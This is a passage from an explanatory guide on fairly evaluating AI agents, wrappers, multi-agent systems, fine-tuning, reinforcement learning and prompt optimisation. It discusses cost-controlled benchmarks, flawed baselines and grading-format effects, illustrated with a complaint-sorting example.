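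Programming suits this approach because a tool can run the code. For a complaint, software can check that "repairs" is a real department but not that it's the right one, so the wrapper can at best take a vote among repeated attempts. Suppose the model picks the right department for a complaint 60% of the time and the same wrong department otherwise. The majority of three attempts is right with probability 0.6^3 + 3 × 0.6^2 × 0.4, or about 65%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 35%. So voting helps with complaints the model usually gets right and hurts with those it usually gets wrong, and the overall gain tends to be modest.

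A wrapper that calls the model many times can improve results partly through the extra attempts, whatever the calls are meant to do. A tool that drafts an answer, criticises it and drafts it again has had two attempts. If it beats a single attempt, its makers can't tell whether the criticism helped until they also test two attempts without it.

### Comparing systems at equal cost

The case for testing agents at controlled cost owes much to Kapoor and colleagues, whose re-run of three coding agents also put a price on each. LDB runs the code it has written and debugs it, LATS explores alternative versions, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. The three simple baselines needed no such machinery:

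- **Retry** gives the model up to five attempts to pass the example tests.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature, the setting for how random the output is, from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5.
- **Escalation** begins with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time the code fails, ending with GPT-4.

The results are averages of five runs in April 2024:

| System | Correct | Cost of all 164 problems |
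|---|---|---|
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

LATS and Reflexion scored lower than a single attempt by GPT-4. LDB matched warming at 2.6 times the cost. Escalation cost a seventh as much as GPT-4 but was less accurate, because the cheap models sometimes wrote code that passed the example tests and then failed the final ones.

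Such results are easiest to read on a graph, with cost along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no alternative is at least as good on both measures and better on one. LATS is far from the frontier, because warming is both cheaper and more accurate. GPT-4's single attempt is also off the frontier, even though no single system in the table is both cheaper and more accurate, because a user could do better by combining two of them. Sending a random 76% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost 0.76 × $2.45 + 0.24 × $0.27, or about $1.93. It would get 0.76 × 93.2 + 0.24 × 85.0, or about 91.2%, right, which is 1.6 points more than GPT-4 for the same money.

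Kapoor and colleagues therefore draw the frontier as straight lines between the best systems, and a new wrapper has to be above those lines to count as an improvement. The slope shows how much extra accuracy costs. Going from escalation to warming adds 8.2 points for $2.18. Going from warming to LDB costs another $3.91 and adds only 0.1 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Cost comparisons have to reflect how people will use the system. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, gives a model the whole novel and asks every question about it at once. In that setup, retrieval costs about half as much as giving the model the full text. But readers normally ask one question at a time, which makes the model process the whole novel again for each question. Kapoor and colleagues found that when questions are asked separately, retrieval is about as accurate as using the full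 text and more than 20 times cheaper.

These coding problems were short, but many of the same researchers went on to test agents on much longer tasks.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) introduced a common harness that can run different agents with different models, and used it to test nine models on nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same wrapper on only two of the nine benchmarks.

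Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven. Raising reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers, left accuracy the same or made it worse in 21 of 36 comparisons. On the public *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, two systems share first place on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, with 9.2%. OpenAI's o3 in a wrapper that can use tools cost $111.11, while the smaller o4-mini in a minimal wrapper cost $1.74.

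In one study that held the models constant, wrappers made for a particular benchmark usually outperformed a general-purpose one. The specialised wrapper did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of real software repairs. However, the general wrapper was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons, so some of the specialised wrappers' advantage may come from spending more.

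Another of the paper's examples is less useful for judging wrappers because it varies both the wrapper and the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, the SeeAct wrapper with GPT-5 cost $171 and the Browser-Use wrapper with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, with accuracies only about two points apart. The more informative finding is that Claude models generally did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

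A wrapper can also leak the answers. One wrapper that came with the official version of a customer-service benchmark contained worked examples from that benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this from the logs after they had paid for the runs, and dropped the wrapper from their results. Checking the model's training data would not have revealed the leak.

### When the best wrapper depends on the model

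The leaderboard's most striking result came later. The team had tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard with CORE-Agent, the wrapper made for that benchmark. Then, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the model did far better in a wrapper built on Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. They spent three days checking his results and agreed. The leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, together with its main table, give these scores:

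| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Correcting grading errors by hand raised the score from 77.8% to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The older model leads by nine points in CORE-Agent, but the newer one leads by 36 in Claude Code. An evaluator who used only one wrapper would have drawn the wrong conclusion about either the models or the benchmark.

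*MedicalHarness* (2026) proposes a way to measure this kind of dependence. The evaluator runs every model in every wrapper several times and divides the variation in scores among the wrapper, the model, their interaction and chance. A wrapper's effect is its average score across models minus the overall average, and a model's effect is its average score across wrappers minus the overall average. The interaction is how much a particular pairing gains or loses beyond those two effects. Differences between repeated runs of the same pairing show how much of the variation is due to chance.

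The CORE-Bench table gives a small example. Measured by sums of squares, the model accounts for about 21% of the variation, the wrapper for 21%, and their interaction, meaning how well a particular model and wrapper suit each other, for 58%. The table has no repeated runs, so chance can't be separated from these effects.

Claude Code is not always such an improvement. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested the same Opus 4.5 on a different set of long tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared Claude Code with its own much simpler wrapper, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. When METR resampled the data many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, beat another of METR's wrappers in only 14.5% of the samples. Each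 model had the same token budget in both wrappers, and quadrupling the budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

METR notes that developers mostly use Claude Code and Codex with a person checking in on the work, which its tests did not include. If a simple loop can match Claude Code, as METR's result suggests, the 36-point gap between the wrappers on CORE-Bench may be due less to how good Claude Code is than to how badly CORE-Agent suited a newer model.

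Larger comparisons from 2026 mostly find that the model matters more than the wrapper on average. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three coding wrappers on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the wrapper 0.3%. All three wrappers were general-purpose, so the results are weak evidence about wrappers made for a particular job. Even among these three, one model scored 5.8–7.5 points lower in one wrapper than in the other two. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between wrappers.

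Averages like these can hide large effects on particular benchmarks. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the wrapper can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. But small tests can exaggerate the effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching wrappers moved GPT-4o's score by as much as 0.267. The test had only 15 tasks, so that is a difference of four tasks, and chance variation in a single run was about two.

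### One agent or several

A multi-agent system is a wrapper in which several models, or several copies of one model, take different roles and exchange messages. They might debate an answer or divide a question into steps. All those messages use tokens, so comparing such a system with a single short attempt is especially unfair.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same cap on thinking tokens, those that a model uses for intermediate reasoning. The questions required several linked facts. These are average scores for four models on two benchmarks, for three of the designs:

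| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Steps in sequence | Best of several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.370 | 0.364 | 0.280 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.388 | 0.379 | 0.333 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.420 |

With a cap of 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. The single agent led at 1,000, but by 10,000 its lead over debate had almost vanished. The single agent also generally used fewer tokens than the other systems under the same cap.

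Tran and Kiela give a mathematical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to a single agent, and M the messages that agents write from C and pass on. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I is the amount of information one variable gives about another. The messages can lose information about the answer that was in C, but they can't add any. An agent that made perfect use of C would therefore do at least as well as one that made perfect use of M.

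Real models can miss information in their context, and dividing up the work may help them find it. To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced part of the context with random words. The single agent still did better with 30% replaced, but the agents working in sequence were clearly better with 70% replaced. They tested this on only one fairly small model, but the result suggests that multi-agent systems can help when the input is very noisy.

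*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks. All used GPT-4.1 and had access to the same tools. The single agent got 76.7% right. One multi-agent system, EvoAgent, got 79.7% with 1.27 times as many tokens, and it beat the single agent in all three runs. The other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent. One of these, ChatEval, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. In one run on school mathematics problems, its discussions changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and only six wrong answers to correct ones.

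These systems had the same step limits but not the same total token budget. Three of the systems that lost used between a third and a half of the single agent's tokens, so they may have lost partly because they did less work. EvoAgent won but used more tokens than the single agent, and the study did not test a single agent with an equally large budget.

The winner also changed with the task. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require browsing and reading files, a system called Jarvis scored 46.7% against the single agent's 37.6%, using 28% fewer tokens. EvoAgent scored slightly below the single agent. GAIA has only 165 tasks, and Fu and colleagues ran each system once, but Jarvis's lead is large enough to take seriously.

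Some of the benefit of a multi-agent system may come from its sequence of steps rather than from having several agents. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one agent that worked through all the roles in a single conversation matched or slightly beat multi-agent versions whose agents all used the same model. It was also much cheaper to run, because the model could reuse stored calculations for text it had already read.

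On the other side, *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) reports that a multi-agent method that adjusts its workflow as it runs beat a single agent by about 7–12% on five models, with the same budget of turns on every task. Turns vary in length, so the two may not have used the same number of tokens. Still, the result is evidence that coordination can help beyond the extra computation it uses. Makers of a multi-agent tool need to run a single agent on their own task with the same budget, because published results on either side can't settle the question for their product.

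### Older models and closed products

The ladder of comparisons holds the model fixed, but rival products rarely use the same model. Suppose the complaint sorter runs on a year-old model, and the newest model scores 80% with only a careful prompt. The sorter's wrapper still adds eight points over a careful prompt on the older model, but a customer would do better to drop the tool and use the newer model.

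The CORE-Bench scores are a reason to doubt any promise from the vendor that it can switch models and keep its eight-point gain. A wrapper's gain with one model can grow, vanish or become a loss with another. The vendor would have to switch and then run the whole ladder again to measure the wrapper's effect on the new model.

Using a model that is a few months older can affect results more than any wrapper. On the leaderboard, *Claude Code* scored 42.2% on CORE-Bench Hard with Opus 4.1, from August 2025, at a cost of $332, and 77.8% with Opus 4.5, from November 2025, for $87. These costs ignore discounts for text that a model has already processed, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* page. A study that compares a finished product with a general model should therefore name both models and give the date of each test.

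Outsiders often can't find out which model a product uses. Customers of a closed product, such as the medical question-answering service OpenEvidence, can't switch off its retrieval or count its calls to the model. If it beats a general model, the reason could be its documents, its prompt, further training or more attempts. Evaluators also can't match the computation used for each answer, because they can't infer it from the subscription price. The product may also change during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping its address the same.

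An outsider can still learn something by starting with the simplest baseline, a general model with a one-line prompt. If this baseline matches the closed product, the product has no measurable advantage on that test. If the product wins, the evaluator can give the general model a careful prompt, then web search or similar documents, then repeated attempts, and check after each addition whether the product still leads. Any remaining lead could still come from a better or specially trained model, and only the vendor can rule that out, by running the product's model without the wrapper.

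### When the source of the gain does not matter

A company choosing between finished products today is buying the whole tool, so it can ignore the ladder. Running the tool on another model, or without its retrieval, would test a product that nobody sells. The company needs to compare the tool as sold with the best alternative it could use, testing both on its own complaints and counting the full price of each.

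Whether the tool is worth buying depends on the company's alternatives. If the company employs a programmer, these include the middle rows of the ladder. It could rent the model, write a careful prompt and add a plain search, and get 75% for perhaps a few days' work, or 77% if it also paid for three attempts. It should then compare those options with the tool's 78%, its price, and any support and maintenance the vendor offers. A company with nobody to build or maintain such a system doesn't have those options, so the tool may be good value for it even though the vendor's own design adds only one point.

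The source of the gain matters again if the company is about to sign a five-year contract. When 15 of the 16 points come from a rented model and methods anyone can copy, rivals can catch up quickly, and the price may fall well before the contract ends.

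## Comparing fine-tuning with prompting

The vendor's wrapper doesn't change the rented model's weights. The vendor could instead download a smaller open model and train it on the company's past complaints. Even if that model then sorts more complaints correctly, a better prompt might have brought the same improvement without training. Many published comparisons can't rule this out, because the researchers put much more work into one method than the other.

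### Four ways to use the same examples

Say the vendor keeps 1,000 of the company's 4,000 past complaints as a validation set and uses the other 3,000, with their recorded departments, to improve the model.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the recorded answers. The model is given a complaint and assigns some probability p to the correct department. The training program calculates a loss of −log p, which is about 1.39 when p is 0.25 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. It then changes every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this for all 3,000 complaints, usually several times.

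In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the right ones. A popular version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has the model answer the same complaint several times and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are right and each earns a reward of 1. The average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO changes the weights to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that complaint. The program uses the recorded department only to check the answers, so the model can learn ways of reasoning that aren't shown in any example.

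Few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, puts some solved examples in the prompt before the new complaint. The model's weights stay the same. The model has to process the examples again for every new complaint, so including all 3,000 would take a lot of computation.

Prompt optimisation uses the examples to search for better instructions, so its end product is a piece of text. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name that runs the current prompt on three examples, gives a language model the results with comments on what went wrong, and has it rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those three examples, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set. GEPA picks the next prompt to rewrite from those that hold the best score on at least one validation example, so it doesn't discard a prompt that is mediocre overall but good at unusual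 cases.

### What to match and what to report

| Condition | How it can tilt the comparison |
|---|---|
| Base model (the model before the training under test) | If one side starts from a stronger model, the result says little about training or prompting |
| Examples | Both sides need the same ones, including any written comments on what went wrong |
| Attempts | One side may get several tries at each test question, or a better rule for choosing among them |
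| Computation | Training costs a lot once, and long prompts cost a little on every call |
| Human effort | A team may spend weeks on training settings and an hour on the prompt |
| Running cost | A tuned model may need its own server, and a prompted one may need a more expensive model |

Evaluators can match the first three exactly. The others are hard to equalise, so evaluators can usually only report them for both sides.

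In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) attribute the contradictory results of earlier comparisons to unequal conditions. Some studies that favoured prompting had fine-tuned the model with only one or a few passes through the training data. Some that favoured fine-tuning had compared models of different sizes or given the two methods different numbers of examples.

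Ghosh and colleagues ran their own experiment on artificial languages, made of strings of symbols that follow a set of grammar rules. No model could have seen these languages before. The researchers gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 1 and 1,024 example strings, either as training data or in the prompt, with no instructions in either case. Fine-tuning could go through the examples up to 50 times, and the prompt could repeat them up to 16 times. The researchers compared each method at its best number of repetitions.

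A fine-tuned model and a prompted one can assign different probabilities to the same string for reasons unrelated to how well they learned the grammar. To compare them fairly, the researchers tested whether each model gave valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones, including some that were only a small edit away from being valid.

Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language as the examples, although prompting came close in some models. On strings from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when that language was similar to the first. Larger models learned better from prompts but not from fine-tuning.

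This is good evidence about learning a pattern from examples alone. It probably understates how well prompting works for a task like sorting complaints, because a model has already learned what a boiler is, and one sentence in a prompt can describe what the repairs department does. With the artificial languages, the models had no relevant prior knowledge to use, and the prompts could not include explanations. Ghosh and colleagues also gave both methods the same data but not the same amount of computation.

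### Testing all four combinations

A vendor can train a model and improve its prompt as well, so a full comparison needs four scores. These are invented results for the small open model on the 400 test complaints:

| | Plain prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 60% | 72% |
| Tuned model | 74% | 76% |

Fine-tuning appears to add 14 points with the plain prompt, but it adds only 4 when each model gets its best prompt. Prompt optimisation adds 12 points to the untuned model and 2 to the tuned one. The gains from the two methods overlap a great deal, perhaps because both teach the model what each department handles and to answer with only a department's name.

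All these differences are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A vendor that has already optimised its prompt can expect training to add 4 points, or 16 complaints out of 400. A vendor with time for only one method should compare 74% with 72%, a difference of eight complaints. The 14-point figure is the one most likely to appear in an advertisement, but it applies only to someone who would otherwise have used the plain prompt.

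The vendor has to run the prompt optimiser separately on each model, with the same budget, because a prompt that works well on the untuned model may work poorly on the tuned one, which fine-tuning has adapted to the prompt used in training.

### Base models that scored too low

The top left cell of that table has caused the most problems. In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that credited reinforcement learning with making models reason better. One of them, *Spurious Rewards*, improved a model's mathematics with random rewards. Another used a single training example, and three used the model's own confidence as the reward. Most of the seven reported a score for the base model well below its score in the developer's own tests or in a standardised evaluation. In several, the trained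 model did worse than the base model did in those better tests.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, *Spurious Rewards* started from about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The standardised evaluation had found 64.3%. That difference of 15 points changes the results a good deal:

| What the training rewarded | Gain in the paper | Gain if the base model scores 64.3% |
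|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | about 14 points |
| Answers at random | 21.4 points | about 6 points |
| Any answer in the right format | 16.4 points | about 1 point |

The right-hand column assumes that better testing would help only the base model. If better testing also added 15 points to the trained models' scores, the original gains would remain. The essay couldn't check this because it compared published scores, and the trained models were apparently not available to re-test. Stoltz and colleagues describe what seems to be this essay as a failed replication, but it did not repeat anyone's training. The essay gives good reason to distrust the size of the gains, but it doesn't show that they were zero.

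Chandak and colleagues suggest several ordinary causes. The prompt may have used the wrong format, or the grading software may have missed answers. The researchers may not have used the recommended randomness setting for the model, or they may have cut answers off too early or left out worked examples. If fixing these problems produces the same improvement as training, the training has not taught the model to reason.

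One of the seven papers had made some of these checks itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained models on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. They also put the same problem, with a solution written by the model, into the prompt of the untrained model. These are the scores on MATH-500:

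| Model | Untrained, plain prompt | Untrained, example in the prompt | Trained on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 59.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 75.4% | 79.2% |

Including the example in the prompt improved the larger model's score by 24.4 points, compared with 28.2 for training. For the smaller model, the gains were 23 and 36.8 points, so training had a much clearer advantage. The table omits the fourth combination, the trained model with the example in its prompt.

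The choice of example mattered. Four standard examples from the model's developer raised the larger model only to 59.2%, so a researcher who used those would have concluded that prompting could do little. Choosing the sail problem also took more data than a single example, because Wang and colleagues first trained the smaller model on 1,209 problems to see where its success varied most, although many other problems worked nearly as well. They also reported results for the version from the training run with the best average on the test benchmarks, which favours training.

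Much of the improvement came from getting the model to finish its answers properly. The problems ask for the final answer in a box, a piece of typesetting code that grading software detects. Before training, only 60% of the smaller model's responses contained a box. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer the software could read, right or wrong, the score on MATH-500 rose from 36% to 65%. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 73.6%.

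However, when another language model judged the base model's responses and ignored the box, it marked 35.8% correct, almost the same share as the grading software did, so the base model had not simply been putting correct answers in the wrong place. About 40% of the responses ended in repetition, and some of those may never have reached an answer. Training fixed a real fault that any user would have noticed, but one example in the prompt could partly fix it without any training.

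### Answers that the grading software misses

In other tests, the base model does give the right answer and the software fails to read it. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, shows how this can look like learning. Asked about a runner's speed, a base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it ended with the letter B in a box. Software that reads only boxes marked the first response wrong and the second right. On 500 science questions, it credited the training with a gain of 30.6 points. Lyu then scored the same responses with software that accepts either style, and the gain fell to 9.8 points. The share of the gain that came from the format is:

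(30.6 − 9.8) / 30.6 = 68%

Lyu repeated this for four pairs of models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, but it fell to 4.0 when one program read both styles. In the pooled results, format accounted for 82% of the gain. When language models read the responses instead of Lyu's program, that share was 77%.

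The format share was only about 2% for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. On MATH-500, both the 7-billion-parameter models and their trained versions boxed nearly every answer that Lyu's program could read, so misread answers probably don't explain much of the gap that Chandak and colleagues found there. Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which grading software to apply to which test, so the 82% is not an estimate of the error in any published paper.

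The measured gain can depend heavily on a small piece of code. On those 500 science questions, four scoring programs from public repositories gave gains of 30.6, 30.6, 1.0 and −1.8 points for identical text. Researchers who save the responses can check for this without retraining by scoring them with a second program. They can also report how often the software finds any answer in the base model's responses.

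### Base models that were never trained to answer questions

The term "base model" can also mean, more narrowly, a model trained only to continue text, with no later training to follow instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that such a model's mistakes are weak evidence of how well it can reason, because it is trained to produce the most likely next text, whether or not that text is correct. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the error, so after the word "Answer:" a model might reasonably continue with a wrong choice and the words "The answer is incorrect because".

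On this view, a plain-prompt score partly measures whether the model treats the text as an exam. Reinforcement learning can raise the score by making the model do this every time. This makes the model more useful, but the higher score is weak evidence that it reasons better. Worked examples in the prompt help in a similar way, by making a correct answer the most likely continuation.

Someone who wants a model to solve mathematics problems would start from one trained to follow instructions, not from a base model that only continues text. Alibaba offers an instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and Wang and colleagues measured it at 73.4% on MATH-500, slightly above the 72.8% that the base version reached after training on the sail problem. Reinforcement learning on all 1,209 problems raised the instruction-following version only to 75.6%. A buyer should care about that gain of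 about two points, while the larger gain over the base version is interesting to researchers who study how training works.

### How many attempts each model gets

The result of a comparison can reverse when both models get more attempts at each problem. Suppose a trained model has a 90% chance of solving each of 70 problems and no chance on 30 others. Its base model has a 30% chance on each of 80 of these problems and no chance on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 63 on average and the base model 24. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 70 and the base model 80.

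Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. With one attempt, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models, in one case by nearly 30%. But the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at a set of university-level science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

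Lucky guesses might explain this, since a model with hundreds of attempts can hit on the right number by chance. To check, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems they solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could add new solutions.

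The study gave both models the same prompt, without worked examples. This was often the prompt used in the reinforcement learning, so it suited the trained model. That may partly explain the base model's low score with one attempt, and it makes the base model's lead with many attempts more impressive.

Later studies disagree about how much of the one-attempt gain remains when the comparison is better controlled. According to Lyu, Li and colleagues and Chilaka and colleagues controlled the prompt format in 2026 and found that part of the gain remained. Wang and Heckel, also in 2026, first gave every model, including the base models, a little reinforcement learning to adapt it to the test's format, and the gap largely disappeared. Training of this kind probably helps, but by less than the early papers reported. It is less clear whether it can widen the range of problems that a model can ever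 solve. When Yue and colleagues tested the methods of early 2025, that range often narrowed as training went on, and they called for better methods, such as letting the model interact with an environment over many turns.

For most tools, accuracy on a single attempt matters more. A coding tool that tests its own programs can benefit from a base model's wider range of outputs, but the complaint sorter can't check its answers that way. It needs a model that is usually right the first time, and reinforcement learning seems to provide that.

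### Prompt optimisation against reinforcement learning

The GEPA paper compares GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using the same open model, Qwen3 8B, for both. HotpotQA and HoVer require finding facts in several Wikipedia articles, and IFBench tests whether the model follows precise instructions, such as mentioning a word a set number of times. In PUPA, the model must get help from an outside model without revealing personal details. The other two tasks test mathematics.

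| Task | Untrained, starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks and by six points on average. GRPO led by six points on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition problems. Each system tried every problem five times, so that lead is nine answers out of 150. GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math is less than one question. The large differences are on the two Wikipedia tasks.

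GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task, where a rollout is one run of the system followed by scoring. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But GEPA's full budget for that task was 3,593 rollouts, and nobody could have known after 678 that the rest wouldn't produce a better prompt. Across the six tasks, GEPA's full budgets were 3 to 13 times smaller than GRPO's, which is still a big reduction.

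It's less clear that the comparison was fair to GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues tried several values by hand for the learning rate and two other settings, stopped training when validation scores suggested it, and mostly trained a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model. They saw a similar gap when they trained the whole model on a simplified version of HoVer, so training only the extra weights probably didn't cause it. Too little training might have, since their introduction says that recent projects with GRPO use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. After 24,000 rollouts, GRPO had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so it may have needed more training or better settings.

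The two methods also learned from different information. On the Wikipedia tasks, GEPA's language model read comments that named the articles the system had failed to find, while GRPO got only a score. This is fair if the aim is to pick a method for practical use, since GRPO has no simple way to read comments. But it weakens the broader conclusion that language is a better medium for learning than numerical rewards, because GEPA had more to learn from. This table, too, lacks a fourth cell for GEPA applied to the GRPO-trained model.

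### When the prompt optimiser has too little to spend

GEPA's advantage depends on a large enough budget of model calls. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares GEPA with the paper's own new optimiser, BudgetAPO, under a cap of 250 calls. On the main model, Gemma-4-31B, 15 of 21 GEPA runs used up the budget and returned the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant.", unchanged. Across five models, this happened in 86% of 105 GEPA runs, compared with 13% for BudgetAPO.

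GEPA scores the starting prompt on the whole validation set before it rewrites anything, which took 300 calls on five of the seven tasks. With 1,000 calls, only 5% of the runs on Gemma returned the starting prompt, and GEPA's average score was 71.9%, about the same as BudgetAPO's 71.6% with 250 calls.

A study that tries GEPA on a small budget and finds that "prompt optimisation doesn't help" may never have tested an optimised prompt. Anyone who reports such a result should check whether the prompt changed. The comparison also puts GEPA at a disadvantage, because a sensible user with 250 calls would save calls by choosing a smaller validation set, as Agrawal and colleagues had proposed. Liu and colleagues built the winning method and also ran the losing one, and comparisons set up this way often go wrong in this field.

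Even with a sufficient budget, an optimised prompt doesn't always beat a simple one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, compared GEPA and two similar automatic methods with two simple prompts. One simple prompt told the model to solve the problem step by step, and the other included three worked solutions. They tested three small models on five tasks, and the best automatic method was significantly better than the best simple prompt in only five of the 15 combinations.

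Some of those wins had little to do with the search. On IFBench with one of the models, GEPA's final prompt beat the step-by-step prompt by 6.9 points but scored 1.2 points below GEPA's starting prompt. An evaluator filling in the "optimised prompt" column should therefore also try a few simple prompts, and choose among all of them on the validation set, not the test set.

### Small tuned models against large prompted ones

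Companies often choose between a small model they can train and a much larger one they can only prompt. This choice compares whole products, so the base models don't have to match. In the Nepali sentiment benchmark, the best commercial model had no significant lead over a small fine-tuned one, which suggests that a small tuned model can be competitive. Fine-tuning also greatly improved the two open language models in the software-bug study by Kanatov and colleagues. However, the prompts for the untuned versions had no worked examples, so better prompting might have produced part of that gain.

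Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, tried a more unusual task, which was writing prompts for another model. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 9 billion parameters. It read ten of the other model's attempts at a set of questions and then wrote a prompt to correct the mistakes. Its reward was the other model's accuracy with that prompt. These are the accuracies on the test questions, depending on who wrote the prompt:

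| Prompt written by | Puzzles (Enigmata) | Hard reasoning (BBEH) | Stacking blocks (PlanBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 9B model | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |

The small model won on two of the three benchmarks. Most of its gain on the puzzles came from training. Prompts from the untrained version raised accuracy by 5.5 points over a plain prompt, and prompts from the trained version raised it by 16.8.

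But Singhal and colleagues trained a separate copy of the small model for each benchmark, and each copy wrote 12,800 prompts during training. Scoring those prompts on ten questions each takes about 128,000 answers from the other model. The two large models wrote their prompts after reading ten attempts, without any such training. GEPA, which also tested prompts before choosing one, did worse than the small model on the puzzles and the reasoning problems but better on PlanBench, where it scored 50.8%. The trained copies roughly matched Claude Opus 5 on a logic benchmark that none of them had seen, so some of what they learned was general.

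These results fit the expectation that a small model does best after training on a narrow task with many examples and a clear way to tell right from wrong. Sorting complaints into departments meets those conditions, but writing replies to angry customers mostly does not.

### When each approach has the better case

Volume is the strongest argument for training a small model. Suppose a large model with a long prompt costs 1 cent per complaint, a small tuned model costs 0.2 cents, and training and setting up the small model costs $8,000 (all invented figures). The number of complaints needed to recover that cost is:

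$8,000 / ($0.01 − $0.002) = 1,000,000

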